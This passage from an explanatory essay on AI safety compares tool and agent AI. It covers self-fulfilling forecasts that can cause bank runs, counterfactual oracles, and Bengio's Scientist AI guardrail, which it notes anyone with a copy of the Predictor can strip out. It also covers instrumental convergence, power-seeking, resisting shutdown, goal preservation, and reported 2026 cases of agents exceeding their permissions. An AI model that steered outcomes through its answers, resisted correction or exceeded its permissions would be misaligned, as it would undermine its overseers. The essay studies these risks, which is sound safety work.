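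Karnofsky had thought the distinction might explain why many AI experts weren't worried about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he reported that he had become less confident that it mattered so much as he got to know the field better.

For several years afterwards, events seemed to support his original view. The most general systems were language models that wrote text when asked and otherwise did nothing, which surprised people who had expected general ability to require agency. Developers then gave these models the means to act. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company were labelled as written by AI, up from almost none before the target. The same paper cites a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day, although some may only ask it questions. In the public code that *Comprehension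 Audits* examined, 17% of pull requests had traces of AI use by the end of the period, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. OpenAI also uses agents heavily in its own research.

Gwern's forecast has held up best in software. Developers let models write the code instead of asking them for advice and typing it in themselves, and then began to hand over the checking as well. It is less clear how far this will generalise, because software is an easy case for agents. Tests run quickly and most changes are reversible, so mistakes usually do little harm. By the calculation above, people will probably stay involved for longer in surgery or bridge-building.

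The same model can work as a tool or an agent, so programmers can usually choose between them, as Karnofsky predicted. He also expected them to mostly choose the tool, but they have not, at least in software.

Drexler believes that events have supported his view, because today's "agentic" systems mostly combine several components to perform limited tasks that people set. This describes much of current practice fairly well. OpenAI, for example, says that people still set its research priorities. But his framework always allowed for agents as products, so their spread isn't evidence against it and is only weak evidence for it. A better test would be whether people still make the strategic decisions when a system's suggestions are usually better than theirs, and it is too early to tell.

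### What a person in the loop can still do

A person who receives a system's answer can refuse to carry it out, or can correct it using facts the system never had. For example, a nurse may know that a patient reacted badly to a drug last year at a different hospital, or a driver may see that the recommended road is flooded.

A person's slowness also gives some protection. Suppose a system's advice contains a mistake that takes a day to show up. A person who acts on the advice ten times a day will have made ten errors by then, whereas an agent that acts 10,000 times a day will have made 10,000. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm, as a case where people struggled to work out what had gone wrong before the losses mounted.

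When a person makes the decision, others can also hold her responsible for it. They can ask why she approved the plan, and knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. This only works if she had a real chance to spot the problem. At He and colleagues' company, about half of all pull requests were approved without a comment. Each of those approvals shows who approved the change, but not whether the reviewer understood it or even read it. If a reviewer has forty more pull requests to get through that day, punishing her for missing a subtle bug won't make the next one less likely.

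Even a competent checker can start to do more harm than good as the system improves. Suppose a doctor catches 80% of a system's wrong recommendations but also rejects 5% of the right ones. If 100 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, she prevents 80 mistakes and rejects 45 good recommendations. If the system improves and only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, she prevents 8 mistakes and rejects about 50 good recommendations. Her check is then worth having only if following a wrong recommendation does at least six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In medicine it often will, and she could reject fewer good recommendations by asking for a second opinion first. But if she can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all, her check only adds delay.

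Sometimes a person can check a result without being able to judge how the system reached it. A patient can tell that the pain has gone, and an engineer can load a model bridge until it breaks. Drexler expects AI to write programs together with formal proofs that they work. A simple checker can verify these proofs, so nobody would have to follow the AI's reasoning. Someone would still have to check that the proof covers what the program is meant to do. For example, a program could be proven to sort a waiting list alphabetically when the most urgent patients need to be seen first.

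## Can a system that only answers still steer the world?

A proof is valid or invalid no matter who reads it, so people can take their time checking it. Some other answers change what they describe. A prediction is *self-refuting* if publishing it makes it false, and *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes it true, as when a newspaper forecasts a petrol shortage and its readers rush out and buy all the petrol. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* adds that even an unspoken belief can have such an effect, since a person who believes that she is confident may become more confident.

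In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized the general problem as *performative prediction*. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on data from a fixed source, but in performative prediction, the data depend on which model people use. For example, if a lender's model rates a borrower as a bad risk, the lender charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. A model is *performatively stable* if, once it is in use, no other model would make smaller errors on the resulting data. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would make smaller errors when each is tested on the data its own use produces. A stable model is not necessarily optimal.

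### A forecast that breaks a bank

Suppose depositors trust a forecaster that publishes the probability that their bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below one half, they leave their money where it is, and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If the forecast is one half or more, they rush to withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 0.99. The forecaster's *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. The best possible score is 0, and confident mistakes score the lowest.

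| Published forecast | Chance that the bank then fails | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | −0.20 |
| 50% | 99% | −0.69 |
| 99% | 99% | −0.06 |

Both 5% and 99% are accurate once published, so both are stable in Perdomo's sense, but only 99% is optimal. A forecaster that maximises its expected score will therefore publish 99%, and the bank will almost certainly fail.

The log score normally rewards honesty, because a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. But that result assumes that her forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, and more than one forecast would prove accurate once made, she does best by choosing the one that makes the outcome most predictable. If a reassuring forecast cut the risk of failure to 1% and an alarming one raised it only to 90%, the reassuring forecast would have the higher expected score (−0.06 against −0.33), so the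 same forecaster would choose it and save the bank.

This can happen without any planning by the forecaster. Suppose a firm tests two programs for a year, each on 1,000 banks of the original kind. One always publishes a 5% chance of failure, and the other always publishes 99%. About 50 banks fail under the first program and about 990 under the second. If the firm keeps the program with the better average score, it will keep the second, which causes most of its banks to fail.

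*The Case for Scientist AI*, a paper from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives an example of more direct influence. A footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's World Cup result can forecast a defeat and then play badly.

### Informing and manipulating

In their 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered ways to confine an oracle and shape its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle with goals can use its answers to pursue them, as it could any other action. Gwern lists the related worry that an oracle could make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling the world it has to predict, as the 99% forecast does with the bank.

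Karnofsky's tool was supposed to escape such worries because it has no goals and only shows its user a plan. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) objects that "show the user a plan" sounds harmless only until someone has to write the program. A route planner can draw its plan on a map, but if a much more capable system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers might then require plans that the user can understand. To meet this requirement, the program has to model the user, predict what each possible explanation would lead her to believe, and choose an explanation for that effect.

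In an example Yudkowsky adapts from a commenter, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and it tells him that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the forecast was accurate. Scoring the system on how well the patient fares creates a different problem, because a false statement might help him more than a true one. If the score is his happiness, the system may persuade him to take drugs.

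Critics answered that Google Maps finds short routes without modelling the driver. They argued that Yudkowsky would have to show that every interesting tool is in fact an agent to dismiss tools in general, and that his argument covers only tools that can out-plan humanity. His defenders replied that the dispute had always been about very capable systems, so how today's route planner works is irrelevant.

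The critics are right that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to Karnofsky's sketch, in which the program compares routes and a fixed procedure displays the best one. No step compares ways of telling the driver. The argument begins to apply when someone also selects the wording by its effect on the reader. That doesn't take superhuman ability, because developers already train chatbots to give replies that people rate highly, which rewards replies for how they affect people.

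### Can accuracy alone lead to steering?

In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (October 2019), a company's staff argue over whether a machine that learns only to reduce its prediction errors will start making self-fulfilling predictions, even though nobody built it to plan.

Two days later, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) doubted that this would happen by default and offered a reward for a good argument that it would. He reasoned that a machine might not model itself as part of the world it predicts. The first commenter objected that the machine's model of the world may still include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, which seems to make accurate predictions. It could then learn that banks fail after the Predict-O-Matic publishes a 99% chance of failure, even if it doesn't identify that machine as itself.

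A forecaster can also fall into the pattern without any such knowledge. Suppose it starts with two equally likely theories, that 5% of such banks fail each year or that 99% do. Each year it picks a theory at random, in proportion to its current probability, and publishes that theory's forecast for a new bank. If it publishes 99%, the bank almost certainly fails, and the odds in favour of the 99% theory rise about twentyfold (0.99/0.05). If it publishes 5%, the bank usually survives, and the odds in favour of the 5% theory rise 95-fold (0.95/0.01). Whichever theory it picks first will probably seem right, so it will probably keep publishing that forecast. Whether hundreds of banks survive may depend on that first random choice, even though nothing in the program is designed to produce either result.

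### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong later proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which removes the reward for steering. Before each answer, a random device decides whether anyone will read it. Suppose the device hides one answer in a hundred. The oracle earns a score for how well each hidden answer matches what happens. When people do read an answer, the oracle gets the same fixed score whatever happens. So it can raise its expected score only by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

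If no forecast is published, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. An answer of 5% then has an expected score of −0.20, while 99% has an expected score of −4.38, so the oracle answers 5%. If people do read the forecast, they leave their money in the bank, and the forecast is still accurate.

The drawback is that people have to do without some answers. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the oracle needs about 100 questions for each score it learns from, and someone has to be willing to wait for the result without seeing the forecast. This suits questions about next week's weather better than questions about a bank in trouble today.

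The oracle also estimates what would happen without its warning, while people usually ask what will happen. For example, a second bank has a 60% chance of failing if nobody issues a warning, but the central bank will rescue it if a forecast puts the risk at 50% or more, cutting the risk to 10%. The oracle answers 60%, the rescue goes ahead, and the bank usually survives. The forecast then looks badly wrong, although it was useful because it prompted the rescue.

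A third bank shows that the method can't prevent harm that the oracle has no incentive to cause. Rumours are spreading, and without a forecast the bank fails with probability 0.6. A reassuring forecast would calm people and cut this to 0.05, while a forecast of one half or more would start a run and raise it to 0.99. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.6, because that is the probability of failure if nobody reads its answer, and this answer starts the run.

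In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a goal-free *Scientist AI* that would make its predictions about an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no effect on anything else. A second check would withhold a prediction if publishing it would influence the world unethically, for instance by swaying an election.

### How the Scientist AI is supposed to work

A later version of the proposal no longer has to ignore the system's influence. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast this version with earlier work on oracles, which mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. They instead want to train a system, the *Predictor*, that is very unlikely to develop preferences. They call it *disinterested* because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions.

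The developers begin by rewriting the training data. They enter measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as plain facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a certain source made a claim on a certain date. For example, the Predictor would read that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward.

The Predictor then has to consider separately whether the claim is true when it explains why someone made it. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. An independent laboratory would report success 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so a favourable report should raise the probability that it works to 80%. The manufacturer would print a favourable brochure whether or not the drug works, so even a thousand copies shouldn't change the probability. A model that learns to continue text would learn from those brochures to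 praise the drug. The rewriting is meant to let users ask whether the drug works without getting an imitation of what people write about it.

The Predictor answers a query with a probability, Q(y | x), where y is a statement and x is the context. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Dₙ is the rewritten data. P₀ is the *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible account of how the world works before any data come in. It might favour short accounts, as Solomonoff's method does. The error that training reduces is zero only when Q equals the posterior on every query. A second model, the *Explainer*, can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities while working out its answer.

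Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the range of accounts it considers, though those answers can still be wrong. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared the ideal to the laws of physics, which predict where a rock will land but have no preference about where it does.

### Training that ignores consequences

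The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers may not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its answers. This rules out the firm's test on 1,000 banks. The developers may record which forecasts they published and which banks failed, but may use these records only as ordinary data for a later training run.

The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues have it treat a published forecast as an intervention, like the coin toss that assigns a drug in a trial. It can learn that the bank will probably fail if someone publishes a 99% chance of failure, just as it can learn what happens when a central bank raises interest rates. But training does not reward it for causing either outcome.

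They illustrate the formal version of this rule with a number that moves one step up or down each turn. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore drive the number to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below +5 and 25% whenever it was above, and checking the accuracy of its forecasts would not reveal the steering.

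In this example, up and down are mirror images and were equally likely beforehand. The posterior has the same symmetry, so if it gives a 75% chance of moving up from +3, it must give a 75% chance of moving down from −3. A Predictor that heads for +5 from every position breaks this rule, because it forecasts a 75% chance of moving up from both. A version may still break the symmetry by accident during training. In that case, the rule requires that training not favor a version that heads for +5 over its mirror image, which heads for −5.

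Bengio and colleagues point out a gap in the symmetry rule, which allows a Predictor that pulls the number towards 0 from both sides because that Predictor is its own mirror image. The rule doesn't protect the bank either, because failure and survival were never equally likely, and swapping them would change the probabilities. Symmetry alone therefore can't determine which forecast the system should publish.

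### The guardrail

Before the user sees the Predictor's answer, a surrounding program that Bengio and colleagues call the *Scaffold* queries the Predictor for the probability of some listed harm if the system releases the answer, and if it gives no answer. It compares the two in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 1% to 2% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold, the system withholds it. Any step that selects between answers must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

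LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction. If the risk of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

If the designers listed bank failures as a harm, the guardrail also works in the original bank example, because publishing 99% raises the log-odds of failure by about 7.5 compared with silence, while publishing 5% doesn't raise them at all. If they listed only weapons and poisons, the guardrail would allow the 99% forecast.

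Withholding an answer can also convey information. If depositors learn that the forecaster withholds only alarming answers, a missing forecast may start a bank run by itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where silence carries a risk need a separate analysis.

### What the safety theorem bounds

Suppose that training is still unfinished and the Predictor doesn't yet match the posterior. Could it have errors that happen to let a disaster through? Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a given harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem bounds the probability that training has produced one:

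P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are sorted into bands, so that those in each band have about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

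These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody can directly calculate C or R for a real system. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and the proof then takes a few lines of algebra. The bound is reassuring only if there are good arguments that both C and R are small.

The argument about R is that a serious disaster usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users through slow manipulation, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

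They say that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because mistakes in a neural network often share a cause. If 1% of Predictors had a blind spot for gradual manipulation, those same Predictors might misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the share would be 1%. A blind spot that large should raise the training error if training covers such cases, as the design requires. But the bound requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among all those with a similar error, and how often such blind spots occur is an empirical question.

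Rarity also protects us only if nothing in training favours the rare cases. In his talk, Bengio estimates that someone who chose Go moves at random would have about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of beating a reasonable opponent. AlphaGo learned to win anyway, because its training rewarded winning. So the case for a small C depends on consequence-invariance. Without any reward for harmful outcomes, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some other property that it does favour.

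The whole system also has to be safe when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues list this as a separate condition that a designer must check or assume. The guardrail doesn't guarantee it, because its rule applies only to single answers. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, which is under the threshold, and these effects add up. After 1,000 answers, the odds would have grown about 22,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk would have become about 2%.

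They say the theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, a rigged prior or data set, or harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power. It also doesn't show that agents built around the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact, are safe.

### Which accurate answer does it give?

A Predictor without preferences still has to publish something about the bank. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior itself is never ambiguous. If the question includes which forecast goes out, it has one correct answer: 5% if the system publishes 5%, and 99% if it publishes 99%. A forecast q is consistent if it satisfies

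q = Q(bank fails | the system publishes q)

Both 0.05 and 0.99 do. The Scaffold then uses its audited criteria to choose between them, for example by picking the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

This answers the charge that the Predictor must secretly have a motive, because the choice now happens in code that people can read. But the code has to contain a good criterion, and consistency can't be that criterion because both forecasts are consistent. Suppose the programmers overlooked the problem and wrote a loop that starts at 50%, queries the Predictor about what would happen if the system published that figure, and repeats the query with each new answer. The loop reaches 99% at the first step and stays there. If they had started it at 49%, it would have settled on 5%, so an arbitrary starting value would determine whether the bank survives.

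Leaving the published forecast out of the question doesn't help, because the Predictor then has to average over the forecasts the system might publish. If it thinks forecasts below and above one half are equally likely, it answers 52% (the average of 5% and 99%), and publishing that figure starts the run.

Some questions have no consistent answer. The second bank has a 60% chance of failing if the forecast is below 50%, but only a 10% chance if the forecast is 50% or higher, because that brings a rescue. No forecast can therefore match the risk that results from publishing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold could then publish the forecast closest to the resulting probability. In whole percentages that is 49%, which is 11 points too low and leaves the bank with a 60% chance of failing. A forecast of 50% would be 40 points too high, but it would be better to publish because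 it would bring the rescue and cut the chance of failure to 10%.

So answers still steer the world under this design, but the steering moves out of the Predictor, where nobody could see it, and into rules that people write and can argue about. Taking questions after his talk, Bengio said that society should decide what counts as harm, preferably democratically.

### Can anyone train such a system?

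Much of the design is still a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues don't provide a finished method for rewriting the data. They also want the Predictor trained from scratch rather than adapted from an existing language model. They suggest that experiments with an adapted language model could still provide evidence about whether the approach is safer and more accurate.

Exact Bayesian inference is usually impossible at this scale, so accuracy is guaranteed only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real system can leave safety margins and withhold answers when it is uncertain. They add that an imperfect approximation doesn't by itself make training favour steering the world.

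Some critics object that a system can't learn causes without acting, but this one could still learn from reports of other people's experiments.

Consequence-invariance is also hard to verify. Bengio and colleagues say that outsiders could hardly test or certify it from a system's behaviour, and that they haven't yet worked out exactly how the formal rule relates to the plain-language one. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim.

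Companies also face commercial pressure to break the rule. The obvious way to judge a forecasting product is to check how its published forecasts turned out, as the firm with the 1,000 banks did. Even a company that followed the rule during training could sell three versions and drop the two with the worse records, which would select the remaining version by its consequences.

When someone at the talk asked which part might be hardest, Bengio pointed to the meaning of statements that nobody can check directly. In the Predictor, a sentence such as "this drug is safe" might come to stand for something slightly different from what people mean by it. He thought this was unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and suggested tests that compare the Predictor's usage with an ordinary language model's.

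A related difficulty is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report the information it has. Bengio doesn't claim to have solved this, and accepts that the Predictor may answer "unknown" even when it has the information. But he argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers. This may be enough for a guardrail, because the system can refuse an action whenever the Predictor isn't confident that the risk is low.

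### Putting the agency back

Users can easily build an agent from the Predictor by calling it in a loop and carrying out its answers, as the scaffold did with the language model in the website example. Bengio and colleagues expect this and say that their guarantees don't rule it out. They would put any agency a task needs into explicit code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check each proposed action for harm.

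Giving a system a written goal has an advantage over training a model to pursue goals, because people can read the written goal and delete it, whereas the goals a network picks up in training may not be written anywhere. But a written goal can still be bad, and someone may write one in order to do harm.

The guardrail won't necessarily stop her, because it is part of the Scaffold, and the Predictor on its own answers every query. Anyone who obtains a copy of the Predictor can write a new Scaffold without the guardrail and ask about the toxin again. LawZero acknowledges that the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle but has no preference for following it.

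Another objection is that agents could outcompete such a system, since scientific work often requires running experiments, searching databases and adapting to the results. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold can do all of this without changing the Predictor. The Predictor may use search results to improve its current answer, but developers must not train it to choose searches for their effects on the world. If developers trained the Predictor on the results of its own actions, Bengio and colleagues' analysis would no longer apply to it.

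Giving up that training is a significant loss, since developers have found it an effective way to improve agents. A company that follows the design has to improve its agent by rewriting the Scaffold or adding a separate model that proposes actions for the Predictor to check. If the separate model learns from the results of its actions, it may learn to propose harmful actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. Bengio mentions this danger in his talk and says he has plans to deal with it, but the 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

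## Which arguments about AI risk depend on the pursuit of ends?

One reason to keep ends out of a predictor is the argument that almost any end could make a capable agent dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* and a later book. It is usually called *instrumental convergence* because agents with very different ends are expected to converge on the same means. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith lists five of these means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming better at thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Each gives an agent more power, which Carlsmith defines roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives.

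### From paperclips to power

Suppose a program runs a paperclip factory. The argument that it will seek power rests on five premises, and a program that only answers questions doesn't satisfy all of them:

| Premise | Program whose end is to make paperclips | Program that only answers questions about paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues an end | Yes | No |
| More power would serve that end | Yes, because more machines make more paperclips | It has no end to serve |
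| It knows what more power would achieve | Yes | Yes |
| Its end covers a long enough period for the power to pay off | Depends on the end | No, though it can do the sums for any period |
| It can act to gain power | Yes, if it can order steel and build machines | Only if someone acts on its answers |

If the factory's owner asks the second program how to make the most paperclips in a year, it may well answer "get more machines" and support this with accurate figures. But it won't get any machines itself because, like the insurance assessor, it can identify the means to an end without having that end.

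The period matters because gaining power takes time. Suppose a program controls a machine that can either make 1,000 paperclips a day or spend 30 days building a second machine. If the program has 45 days, it should keep making paperclips, which yields 45,000. Building first would leave only 15 days for two machines to make 30,000. If it has 90 days, building first yields 120,000 paperclips instead of 90,000.

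Now suppose that every new machine can also build a copy of itself in 30 days. If the program has 360 days, one of its best plans is to have the machines spend the first 300 copying themselves and making no paperclips. It then has 1,024 machines, which make about 61 million paperclips in the remaining 60 days. A single machine making paperclips for all 360 days would make 360,000. If the same machines could make staples, a program with the goal of making staples would spend its first 300 days the same way.

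Some writers on AI risk therefore compare an agent to a fire, which burns fuel to make heat that ignites more fuel. An agent uses its knowledge and resources to get more of both, and turns to its actual end late. Small differences in growth rate also become large differences in size. An agent that doubled its machines every 25 days would, after 300 days, have four times as many as a rival that started with the same number and doubled them every 30. But real agents run short of materials such as steel and meet objections from neighbours and governments, so how far they can grow like this is an empirical question.

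The argument also doesn't hold for every end. A program whose only end is to switch itself off has no use for more machines, and one that aims to make paperclips but never to expand the factory without permission would have to ask before expanding it. Carlsmith claims only that we should expect power-seeking "in general and by default" from sufficiently capable planners whose objectives have gone wrong.

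Carlsmith gives a small example from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated players learned hide and seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the players did. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded their permissions, although doing so is not always a way of seeking power.

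### Planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith is concerned with *existential risk*, the risk that humanity permanently loses its long-term potential, for instance by dying out. He looks for this risk in systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people and the environment. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use this knowledge in its plans.

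AlphaGo has agentic planning but not strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may contain a lot of information about power, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as an agentic planner if it isn't choosing its words to promote an objective.

By the same test, a system that can only answer questions does count if it chooses its answers to promote an objective. The forecaster seems to do this when it publishes a 99% chance of bank failure because the resulting bank run will improve its score.

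Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because other failures are easier to contain. Suppose a program that controls an electricity grid has a faulty objective, and during certain storms it supplies only one of two towns. This could do a lot of harm, but engineers can switch the program off once they notice. Stopping it would be much harder if it resisted being removed or broke into other computers to improve its calculations. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is also difficult to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

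In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to over 10%. He also wrote that it would be a substantial comfort if systems without planning and strategic awareness turned out to be just as useful. Gwern's economic argument for agents matters here because if customers strongly prefer agents to tools, companies have a reason to build the systems that Carlsmith worries about.

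### A dangerous plan that nobody wanted

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a LessWrong essay by Veedrac, argues that removing the ends may not be enough if a good enough plan is dangerous whoever carries it out. Veedrac imagines a language model that has excellent intuition but no wants or memory, and can think for only about ten seconds at a time. Its owner asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would ask the model for ideas, ask it to turn each idea into code, and run the code.

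The owner doesn't run the program. If he had, Veedrac writes, it might have improved itself, spread across his computers and eventually killed everyone in its pursuit of paperclips. The model suggested the program because it was good at finding effective ways to do things, and running the program would be an effective way to get paperclips, not because it secretly wished for this to happen.

Searching through more plans can make a system more dangerous without giving it an end. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for getting paperclips, and ten of them produce far more than the rest because they involve seizing other people's factories. A system that looks at ten plans at random and recommends the most productive will recommend one of those ten about 10% of the time. If it looks at 100 plans, the figure is about 65%, and if it looks at all of them, it will always recommend seizing factories.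 The question didn't mention other people's property, so the system ranks the plans only by how many paperclips they produce. It has no stake in the result and would rank plans for preventing factory seizures just as readily.

The example assumes that the most productive plans are also the harmful ones. One commenter on the essay pointed out that many highly optimised answers are harmless, such as the length of a piece of wood measured to the nearest atom. Veedrac agreed that the measurement is safe, but said this is because the task leaves little freedom. On this view, an estimate is safer than an open-ended plan, even if the same system produces both.

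Another commenter objected that the essay separates planning from acting too neatly, because an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. Veedrac answered that the model in the story also works step by step, suggesting each action based on what has happened so far, and that being able to suggest good actions is still different from taking them. The scaffold that restarted a website worked the same way, so this answer is plausible. But the program in the story, like that scaffold, has a written goal and a way to act on it. The story therefore shows that a few lines of code can supply an end, not that this kind of disaster can happen without one.

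Veedrac also accepts that the owner's decision not to run the program counts in favour of systems without ends. If an intelligent agent had wanted him to run it, refusing would have been much harder. The agent might have hidden what the program did or offered him something in return.

### Which risks remain for answering systems?

An answering system without ends won't resist being switched off, hide its mistakes or try another approach when someone blocks the first. The remaining risks come from what people do with its answers. Someone with bad aims can ask for a plan and supply the agentic planning and strategic awareness that the system lacks. Even well-meaning people can carry out a plan without noticing a harmful side effect, especially if no human can check the plan. Someone can also turn the system into an agent by running it in a loop. Harmless advice can be used in dangerous ways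 later, too. In Veedrac's example, a system helps to design faster computers, and somebody else then builds a dangerous AI on them.

Withholding the system from the wrong people helps against the first of these risks but not the second. In both cases, people act slowly enough that others have some time to notice and intervene. People who direct a system step by step also have to communicate with one another and obtain equipment, which investigators may detect. But a powerful organisation could do lasting harm with a system that pursues no ends, so instrumental convergence is not the only route to an existential catastrophe.

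### Two meanings of "intelligence"

So far, the end has been whatever a user or a training process happened to supply. According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which this report calls an end. The thesis implies that a very intelligent system could care about nothing except paperclips, and that we cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent agent to recognise a bad end and give it up.

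In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that could escape human control would need *general* intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

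Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, a chess program considers only moves on the board. To become a danger to humanity, it would have to start thinking about its electricity supply and the people who control it. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think about these things would not also question whether winning at chess was worth it.

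But the general is a doubtful example of reflecting on ends. She gives up the battle for the sake of the war, so her reasoning is still about means. She would be reflecting on her end if she asked whether her country should be fighting at all.

### Would it change its goal?

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a generally intelligent agent could keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or be able to but never do it. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They find all four implausible, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

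The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that two of the four are impossible. A superintelligent AI can by definition do any thinking that people can, so it must be able to reflect on its goals. And in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts towards, so it can't adopt a new goal and fail to act on it.

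Häggström is uncertain how often such an AI would reflect on its final goal, and thinks this may depend on its design. He mainly argues that reflection would rarely lead it to change that goal. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can only judge the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. It will usually make more paperclips if it goes on wanting them, so it keeps its goal.

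Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip-making AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal would never have been paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer defends the claim that final goals are stable, but partly by definition, since any change of mind can count as evidence that the real goal was different all along. It also leaves open which of the two goals a real training process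 would produce.

The appeal to human experience also has a gap, because it shows that intelligence can go together with a willingness to revise one's goals, but not that it must. People have many competing desires and often revise one goal because it conflicts with another. Häggström suggests that our flexibility may come partly from not knowing clearly what we want.

### The Go player and the promise

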